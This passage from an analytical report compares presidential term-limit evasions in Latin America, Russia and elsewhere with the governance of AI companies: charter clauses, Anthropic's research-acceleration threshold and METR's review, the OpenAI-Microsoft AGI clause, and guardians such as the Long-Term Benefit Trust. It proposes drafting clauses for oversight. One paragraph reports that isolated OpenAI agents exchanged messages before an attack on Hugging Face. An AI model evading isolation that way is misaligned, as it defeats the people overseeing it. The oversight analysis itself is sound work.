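A Delaware company can also easily drop its public benefit corporation status. Until 2020, it needed two-thirds of its shareholders' votes to become an ordinary company, but now a simple majority is enough unless the charter requires more. OpenAI would also need the nonprofit's approval to change the mission in its charter. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough if the board proposed the change and the charter required only a simple majority.

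### Clauses that survive a merger, conversion or sale

A well-drafted obligation in a company's charter can survive the charter's replacement, because the company is still subject to the same courts and to most of its existing contracts. Countries lack this advantage, since an assembly that writes a new constitution claims its authority from the people, and nothing in the old constitution can reliably bind it.

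Two Delaware cases show how much the wording matters. In a 1989 case, holders of preferred stock in Warner Communications had a right to vote on harmful changes to the company's charter, but the court held that this didn't cover a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the charter gave preferred shareholders a vote on such changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". When Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary whose charter lacked these protections, the state's supreme court ruled that the preferred shareholders were entitled to vote.

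The following clauses build on that wording and on the presidential cases. They are suggestions, and no AI company has tested the full set.

1. "No change to this obligation takes effect, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise, without the guardian's written consent." This is the Avatex wording, extended to other transactions.
2. "The company may not complete such a transaction until the successor has agreed in writing to perform this obligation, and the guardian may enforce that agreement." After a merger, the surviving company normally inherits the old one's contracts by law. Someone who buys only the assets usually takes on only the obligations they agree to.
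3. "This obligation binds any affiliate that trains, holds or releases the company's models." Togo's limit failed because it applied to a single office, and a limit on one named subsidiary could fail in the same way.
4. "Returns paid and time elapsed before a transaction count after it." Without this, an investor whose returns had nearly reached a cap could start again from zero in a new company. Bolivia's experience suggests that the clause also needs an interpreter whom the company didn't choose.
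5. "The guardian may not give up its shares or its rights under this clause without the approval of a named outside body."

OpenAI's current terms provide some protection against this. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets. It must also approve any change to the charter, "including by way of merger or otherwise", that would "disproportionately" harm its special Class N shares. A merger that weakened every class of stock equally might avoid the second requirement, although the nonprofit could probably still block the deal as a sale of the company.

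The nonprofit can also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, which leaves time to sue but isn't a veto. The memorandum binds only the state, OpenAI and OpenAI's subsidiaries, and has no clause that extends it to an outside buyer.

A stock market listing would be the next test. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, but Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that the company has put the plan on hold to concentrate on safety. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign that OpenAI had amended its charter since the restructuring, and has asked the company to confirm that both the nonprofit's Class N powers and the safety committee's right to approve decisions would survive a listing. The committee's right is in a separate contract that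 OpenAI hasn't published. Depending on that contract's terms, a new charter could leave the right untouched or make it useless.

No successor clause can stop employees from leaving. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to move to a new Microsoft subsidiary. If they had gone, every rule in OpenAI's documents would have stayed in force over a company with almost no staff. A drafter can still make such a move less useful by applying the same obligations to anyone who licenses the models. This would have mattered in 2023, because Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

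## Check who decides what the limit means and when it applies

A limit can stop binding anyone, even if its wording never changes, when a friendly interpreter decides what it means. Presidents have escaped even term limits this way, though these look too simple to misread. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions, or about 12 of the 40. Sometimes the judges only approved restarting the count of terms or delaying an election, but in a few countries they removed the limit by interpretation alone.

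A president can evade a term limit more easily through the courts than through an amendment, because he only has to persuade a few judges instead of running a public campaign. If he already controls the judges, he doesn't need a good argument.

### How four courts removed a term limit

Nicaragua's constitution allowed a president two terms, with a gap of at least five years between them. In 2009 Daniel Ortega and more than 100 mayors, who faced their own limit, challenged this rule. The supreme court held that the constitution's values outranked its rules, and that limiting presidents but not legislators violated the value of equality. It also held that the original drafters' intentions outranked later amendments, and the limit was a 1995 amendment. By that reasoning an American court could discard the Twenty-Second Amendment, because the constitution of 1787 had no term limit. The judges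 added that barring Ortega from re-election would cause his "political death".

The drafters in Honduras had tried much harder to protect their limit. The 1982 constitution allowed a president a single four-year term and banned any amendment to this rule. Anyone who proposed changing it faced a ten-year ban from public office, and people who advocated re-election could lose their citizenship. Yet in 2015 the supreme court let presidents run again without any change to the text.

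A former president and fifteen members of Congress had brought the case. The court reasoned in steps:

1. Honduras had ratified several human rights treaties, including the American Convention on Human Rights, before 1982, so the drafters of the constitution had to respect the rights in them.
2. Those rights included free expression and political participation, which a state may restrict only for an "imperious social need" and only in proportion to it.
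3. The judges found no evidence in the history of the ban that such a need had existed. Even if it had, they wrote, Honduras had since held ten successful elections and no longer needed so harsh a rule.
4. If a conflict remained, judges had to apply whichever norm was more favourable to the individual.

Juan Orlando Hernández, the president who benefited, won a second term in 2017. He had headed Congress in 2012, when it dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber.

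An unamendable clause prevents anyone from lawfully changing the text, but whoever interprets it keeps as much power as before. The interpreter may even face more pressure, as Dixon and Landau warned, because a president has no lawful way to amend the clause. A company charter clause that "nobody may ever amend" would have the same weakness.

Bolivia's constitutional tribunal went further in 2017, after voters had refused to let Evo Morales run again. Like the Honduran judges, it put treaty rights above the limit. It also held that the drafters, who had written the limit into four articles, never really wanted it and had accepted it only as a compromise to get the constitution approved. Most negotiated documents are compromises, so this argument could undo almost any of them. Bolivians elect the tribunal's judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's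 party dominated.

In May 2021 El Salvador's legislature, newly controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, replaced all five judges of the constitutional chamber. The constitution bars anyone who was president in the "immediately preceding" term from running, and lawyers had long understood this to exclude the incumbent. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again, partly because they took the phrase to mean the term before the current one, when he had not been president. He won easily in 2024. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (Gedan and French, 2025) treats all four rulings as part of a new kind of attack on term limits that borrows the language of human rights.

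### A correction that came too late

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, rejected the human rights argument in June 2021. In an advisory opinion requested by Colombia, it concluded that the convention contains no right to indefinite re-election and that countries may ban it to protect democracy. By then Ortega had been in office for fourteen years. El Salvador's judges ruled for Bukele three months after the opinion.

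Bolivia's constitutional tribunal did rely on the opinion in December 2023 to reverse the 2017 ruling and hold that nobody may serve more than two terms. But Morales had left office four years earlier and had since fallen out with President Luis Arce, so the judges no longer had much reason to protect him. An outside interpreter is more useful if it can rule before the limit has failed, and if its ruling binds the people who would rather ignore it.

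### Postponing the date

A president who uses the delay route accepts what the limit means but postpones the event that would make it apply. Only four of the survey's 60 attempts used this route. All four succeeded according to the survey's table, although its introduction gives a success rate of about two-thirds.

Omar al-Bashir also prolonged his rule in Sudan by delaying an election. His first term under the 1998 constitution ended in 2005, but wars in Darfur and the south gave him a plausible reason not to hold an election until 2010. Meanwhile, Sudan adopted a new constitution that again allowed two five-year terms, counted only from the first election under it. The delay therefore gave al-Bashir five extra years and moved the start of the count to 2010, so his limit wouldn't have applied until 2020. The army removed him in 2019.

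A company can do the same if its limit depends on a test that it schedules itself. Outsiders can see a war, but they may never learn that a company has postponed a test.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold that looks almost as clear as a term limit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The company meets the threshold when it observes, or expects, its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

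Presidential terms are easy to count because everybody agrees on what a year is, but AI progress has no agreed unit. Somebody has to choose the measure, the earlier period to compare it with, the models to include and how sure the company must be.

These choices made a large difference when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated the pace of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares the threshold with the results reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

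| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | Barely short |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertain |
| The index under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the assumption |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 | No |
| The judgment of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About 2 | Roughly |

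Even the team's overall judgment was imprecise, since METR wrote that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR also compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the baseline in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of that period, the later speed-up would look bigger than it was.

Whoever makes these choices can therefore put the result on either side of the policy's precise number, so in practice the number works more like a standard than a rule.

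### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic's first published answer, in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, was that AI had produced a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the speed-up had exceeded two.

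METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk.

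The company's position then changed within about a week. At the start of November it warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. In a document dated 9 November that accompanied the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, as Zinner reports, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based the decision on its observations of current models.

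The two November statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows a decision based on what the company expects, which is sensible in a rule meant to give early warning. But this makes the August answer harder to defend, because a company that estimates its speed-up at just below two, while its models are still improving, would normally expect to reach two soon. On a natural reading of "expect", Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August.

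Anthropic can reply that the evidence was ambiguous and that it thought its estimate was probably too high. Nothing shows that it chose its words to avoid the threshold, but the effect was similar to a delay. Almost 17 weeks passed between 15 July, when METR thinks the company may already have crossed the threshold, and the declaration. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months.

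### Who could contradict Anthropic

METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, but couldn't overrule it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

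That is a serious reason, because if Anthropic published a method that doubled the pace of its research, its rivals would copy it and the whole industry might move faster. But the reason gets stronger as research accelerates, so the public would see the least when it most needed to check the company's judgment. Brinsa reports that METR itself complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

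METR still had better access terms for the November assessment than for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. In November, METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

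Better access would make a false answer harder to sustain, but the company would still be the one answering. Congress can demand the missing evidence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Securities law may also have helped, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits. Anthropic announced its decision in a prospectus, which may not be a coincidence, but the timing doesn't prove that the law made the difference.

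Outsiders could see little change after Anthropic met the threshold. The policy requires a delay only in two situations that depend on rivals, and Anthropic did not announce that either applied. It went ahead with its stock market listing later that month. Anthropic did delay its next training run, but the policy does not appear to have required this.

This makes the November declaration weaker evidence of candour than it first seems, because it placed little burden on Anthropic. A company has a much stronger motive to read a threshold narrowly if crossing it would stop a product. OpenAI's decision to pause some of Astra's training in August is better evidence, because OpenAI's rules attached a heavy burden to the highest risk level.

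### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft argued for years over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a dispute that could have cost either of them billions of dollars. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. This arrangement was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control.

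The incentives were the reverse of those in a safety policy. OpenAI would gain by declaring that it had crossed the line, because Microsoft would then lose its rights to the new technology. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to object, and as a party to the contract it could go to court.

*The Information* reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it protected the investors' returns and did little for the clause's original purpose, because it measured potential profit rather than ability. A system that could do nearly every job might earn too little to qualify if it was expensive to run or if rivals forced prices down, while a popular product with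 modest abilities might qualify.

It also left room for argument, because someone would still have to judge whether a system was *capable* of earning the money before it had done so. Deciding what Anthropic "expects" raises the same problem.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Once the panel verified the claim, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to some confidential research methods. The panel was a real improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide, but nobody could ask it to rule if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it.

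The companies removed most of what remained of the clause in April 2026, when they amended their deal again. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology can do. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but those rights are no longer exclusive. The fixed dates and payment cap were a good solution for the two companies because they ended most of the dispute over what AGI means. But the changes did not restore the nonprofit's exclusive control of AGI, and the public took no part in the negotiation.

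### The duty to balance interests

The vaguest of these commitments is a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its stated purpose with the interests of shareholders and others. Anthropic's purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The duty doesn't specify how much weight each consideration should get, so the directors decide.

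Delaware law gives directors a great deal of room. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A court would probably accept a board's decision to release a risky model early if the board recorded that the revenue would pay for safety research, which benefits humanity. It would probably also accept a decision to hold the same model back for six months. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who think the company has wide leeway even in choosing how to measure its benefit to society.

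The duty is more useful as protection for directors. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, whom Ortutay interviewed, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, they had little choice but to accept, because he had offered shareholders far more than the company seemed to be worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations and refuse, but this only helps the mission if they want to refuse.

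Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake in OpenAI would cost about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more, but few others could qualify alone.

For a listed company, the minimum holding needed to sue is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. Many investment funds could therefore sue Anthropic, but an investor is at least as likely to complain that the directors gave too much weight to humanity as too little. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have a better motive, but it holds a single share with no economic rights, which apparently doesn't meet the minimum. Unless the charter or the unpublished trust agreement gives it a separate right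 to sue, it can only try to remove the directors.

### Drafting for a hostile interpreter

A drafter can't eliminate the need for interpretation, but can decide in advance who interprets the limit and what happens when its meaning or application is unclear. The following clauses are inferences from the cases above, and no company has tested them together.

1. "The threshold is met when the upper end of the estimated range reaches 2.0, using the index, baseline and method in the schedule." A numerical trigger needs a method attached to it. METR's main analysis gave a central estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold would be met under this clause, but not under one that used the central estimate. The price is more false alarms, since the true figure could have been 1.5. That is acceptable if the first consequence is a short pause and a closer look, but less so if it is an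 indefinite halt.
2. "If the index stops measuring the pace of research well, the panel chooses a replacement, and the old trigger applies until it does." Without this, a company could either outgrow its test or follow a number that no longer serves the purpose, as in the reported profit definition of AGI.
3. "The guardian, any director or the outside evaluator may ask the panel whether a threshold is met. Its answer binds the company." OpenAI's panel lacked this power to start without the company. The drafter should also appoint the panel before any dispute, for fixed terms, and prevent the company from dismissing its members. Honduras and El Salvador both replaced their judges before the rulings that mattered.
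4. "The company may redact methods from a published finding, but not the finding or the panel's confidence in it." This accepts Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals. The panel itself must see everything.
5. "The company completes the tests by 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 December, whether or not it plans a release." A missed date is much easier to spot than a slow evaluation. The dates should run from signature, because al-Bashir's count began only when he held an election.
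6. "If the company misses a test or withholds evidence, or if the panel cannot decide, the threshold counts as met."

The sixth clause matters most because it determines whether missing evidence counts for or against the limit. The Honduran judges counted it against the term limit, which they set aside because they found no proof that the country had needed it. OpenAI did the opposite when it treated its failure to rule out a critical risk as a reason to pause, which suggests that a company can accept such a default.

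It could still do harm. A failed server or a sick evaluator might stop a billion-dollar training run, and a panel that disliked the company could refuse to decide. A 14-day grace period, which only the panel can grant and only once per test, would deal with most accidents. If the panel refused to decide, the contract could let the company replace it with a second panel that an outside body had already named.

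The duty to balance needs a different fix, because no test can show whether directors have struck the right balance. The drafter can rank the interests for the few decisions that matter most, as OpenAI's current terms do by putting the mission first in decisions about safety and security. The guardian should also have a contractual right to sue over those decisions, no matter how few shares it owns.

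## Check who picks the guardians

A president who has to leave office can still try to hand it to someone who will take his orders. In the survey by Versteeg and colleagues, this failed four times out of six. When a limit depends on a guardian, a chief executive who has a say in choosing that guardian can likewise try to pick someone loyal.

### How Putin governed through Medvedev

Russia's constitution allowed a president only two terms in a row, so Vladimir Putin had to step down in 2008. In December 2007 he endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, an aide who had worked with him since the 1990s and had never held elected office. The next day Medvedev said he wanted Putin as his prime minister, and in March he won the election with about 70% of the vote.

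On paper, Medvedev now had far more power than Putin. He commanded the armed forces, directed foreign policy and could dismiss the prime minister. But Putin led the ruling party, which held more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and his appointees still ran most of the security services and ministries. If Medvedev had dismissed Putin, he would have had to govern against all of them. Versteeg and colleagues call Medvedev a "placeholder president".

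Russia's term limit covered only consecutive terms, so Putin needed a loyal successor for just four years. Late in 2008 that successor, Medvedev, proposed lengthening the presidential term from four years to six, starting with the next president, and parliament agreed. In September 2011 he invited Putin to run again, and Putin revealed that the two had agreed on this long before. Putin won in 2012 and made Medvedev prime minister.

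Even Medvedev showed some independence. In March 2011, Russia abstained when the United Nations voted to allow military action in Libya. Putin compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and Medvedev publicly called such language unacceptable.

### Why successors turn on their patrons

A new president quickly gains control of appointments, the police and the budget, so officials who owed their jobs to the old president now need the new one's favour. The old president can't go to court if his successor breaks their bargain, and breaking it may be popular.

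In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed his former vice president, Lenín Moreno, who won the 2017 election. Moreno fell out with him within months and called a referendum that restored the two-term limit, which blocked Correa's return. In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos chose João Lourenço to succeed him the same year. Before dos Santos left the presidency, parliament passed a law protecting the heads of the security services from dismissal, and he stayed on as leader of the ruling party. Lourenço soon replaced several of those chiefs anyway, removed dos Santos's daughter from the state oil company, and took over the party a year later.

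A company founder who picks a guardian can't be sure the guardian will obey, because people given real powers often start to use them. But Putin kept control by making sure that Medvedev didn't choose the people around him. A drafter should therefore check who appoints the guardian and whom the guardian can appoint.

The comparison probably makes guardians look more independent than they are. Lourenço gained control of an army and a treasury, whereas a new trustee usually gets a part-time seat and papers prepared by the company.

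### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had complete legal control of the business. Its board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote.

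On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

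By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

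Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

### What is known about the reasons

The board's announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary in March 2024. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review found a breakdown in trust. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review also ruled out product safety and OpenAI's finances as reasons for the firing. OpenAI never published the full review.

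Toner disputes much of this. She said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor answered by pointing to the review. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a memo of about 50 pages accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from Murati. The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, but it doesn't settle whether he was right. Stokel-Walker writes that the precise dynamics are still disputed three years later.

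The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the support to make that decision last. Nobody overruled the board or amended its rules, and it used the same power to reappoint him. The directors had not prepared an explanation that would persuade the staff, or found an interim chief executive who would stand by them.

The directors' defeat was only partial, since Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024. The staff's letter may have helped OpenAI if the directors had misjudged him, but it would have worked just as well if they had been right.

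### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Since the recapitalisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation and the company have had separate boards, but Inside Philanthropy found that all but one of the Foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps govern the charity that is supposed to supervise him.

The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Among other conditions, the attorneys general required OpenAI to have at least one more director who sat only on the Foundation's board within a year, by late October 2026. For most of that year OpenAI did the opposite, as the Foundation added David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, to both boards at once. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are important enough customers for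 OpenAI to profile on its website.

The second director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced before the deadline that he would join its board and attend the company's board only as a nonvoting observer. On a plain reading, OpenAI has kept its promise.

But the promise was modest. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter and Christiano still sit on the company's board too, so if the Foundation voted on removing the company's directors, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

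Some overlap between the boards is defensible. Shared directors know the business, and two boards with different members might end up in another public fight. Taylor, who chairs both, has argued that the structure keeps "mission-focused governance" at the centre of OpenAI. Shared directors must also take annual training on their separate duties, but training won't help much when the same person has to propose a decision in one meeting and check it in the next. If most Foundation directors sat only on that board, it could include several company directors for their knowledge and still outvote them.

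### The Safety and Security Committee

The separation matters most on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require extra safeguards or stop a release.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which caused delays too, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is some of the best public evidence that a guardian at an AI company does more than approve what managers propose, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

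Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job with its current resources. All the committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why staff matter. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. The attack followed in July. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Part-time directors can only stop what they hear about, and the people who would have had to tell them had missed the danger. An investigator working for the committee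 with access to the company's internal incident reports would have had a better chance of asking the right question in May.

The committee's authority also depends on what counts as a "safety and security" matter, which OpenAI hasn't defined publicly. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example.

### Who has served on Anthropic's trust

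Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic's executives picked the first five. Since then, existing trustees have chosen new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic puts it. Trustees serve one-year terms.

| Trustee | Background | On the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of a global health charity | Since 2023 |
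| Jason Matheny | Head of the research institute RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 to 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of an anti-poverty charity | 2023 to 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of an effective altruism organisation | 2023 to 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | 2026, until August |
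| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | Since October 2026 |

Only Shah remains from the group that the executives picked. This makes the trust more independent of Anthropic's founders than it was in 2023, although earlier trustees still choose each new one in consultation with the company. "Consultation" could mean anything from a courtesy call to an informal veto.

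The trust has not had five trustees since the end of 2023. It had three between Cuéllar's departure in August 2026 and Stubbs's arrival in October, so if a simple majority was enough to appoint a trustee, two people could have chosen the next one.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But the company he was overseeing hired him within months of his appointment, and other trustees now know that this can happen. Trustees who hope for an executive's salary have a financial interest in pleasing the company, even if they own no shares. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave would remove most of this incentive and have few drawbacks.

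Stubbs has a much weaker connection. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty get access to leading AI models, including Claude. He advised a customer, which gave him no obvious reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

One-year terms are short for a guardian. Judges often serve long fixed terms so that nobody can punish them for a ruling by declining to reappoint them. A trustee who annoys the others, or whom the company complains about, may be gone within a year without anyone having to give a reason. It is also unclear how a trustee can lose the seat mid-term. Before the listing, loops noted that the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules about selection. The trust is also party to a second unpublished contract, a voting agreement, which might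 limit whom it can choose as directors.

### How the trust has used its power

The trust was slow to use its main power. Under a timetable from 2024, it could elect one, then two, then three of the board's five directors, reportedly reaching three by the end of that year. It chose Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its choices became a majority only in 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced at the time.

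That majority ended in May, when Kreps resigned. loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. Five months later, the trust still hadn't filled the seat, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The delays may have innocent explanations. Few people are qualified to be a director of Anthropic, free of conflicts and willing to serve, and a careful choice may be worth a long wait. Perhaps the trustees also saw no dispute in which a fourth vote would matter. But a guardian with an unfilled seat has less power than its documents give it, and for much of its existence the trust had fewer directors on the board than it was entitled to.

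The trustees have some rights to information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain important actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Trustees who object can't veto the plan and must rely on their directors to vote against it. Their right to request outside reviews under the safety policy is more useful, because they don't have to wait for the company to tell them something.

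There seems to be no public case of the trust refusing something Anthropic's managers wanted. It may have refused privately, or the managers may have dropped plans they expected it to oppose, as Jerry Rawlings dropped the idea of a third term. Outsiders can't tell whether either of these happened or the trust always agrees.

### Whether guardians need to understand AI safety

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his conclusion. Anthropic told investors that the trust was intended to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in office in October had made a career in AI safety. Christiano, a former trustee, had, but he left in 2024 for the US government's AI safety institute and now helps oversee OpenAI. The choice of trustees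 will matter even more if Mowshowitz is right that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Anthropic answers that it wants trustees with expertise across many areas. Their main job is to choose directors and give advice, which takes judgment about people and institutions. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis, and Stubbs has spent his career deciding how much to trust difficult measurements. Independent AI safety experts are also scarce, since many experts in the field have worked for one of the leading companies or hope to.

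This is a good answer for choosing directors. It is weaker when trustees have to approve a Risk Report that relies on what rivals are doing, because they then have to judge a technical argument written by some of the world's leading experts, who work for the company. They can't count on their directors to judge it for them either. KSL reports that in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has plenty of experience deciding whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, which is more relevant than it may sound, but neither man is an AI researcher.

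OpenAI's committee has two such researchers, but they are a small minority on the board it reports to. Anthropic's trustees are properly separate from the company's board but have less technical knowledge. Anthropic's problem is easier to fix because the trust has an empty seat and could hire its own technical staff.

### What an auditor should ask about a guardian

1. **Who nominates the guardians?** Ask how the last three appointments happened, who first suggested each name, and whether the company objected to anybody. If the company suggested all three, the guardians' right to choose is mostly formal.
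2. **Who pays them, and who might pay them later?** Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, which is sensible, but an auditor should check whether the company can cut or delay the fee during a dispute. The rules should also cover jobs, consulting and donations to a guardian's own organisation.
3. **Who can remove them?** This includes declining to renew a term. A single term of five or six years would protect a guardian better than a series of one-year terms, provided that an outside body can remove someone for misconduct.
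4. **How long can a seat stay empty?** A deadline of 90 days, after which a named outside body fills the seat, would stop a guardian's majority from lapsing through delay.
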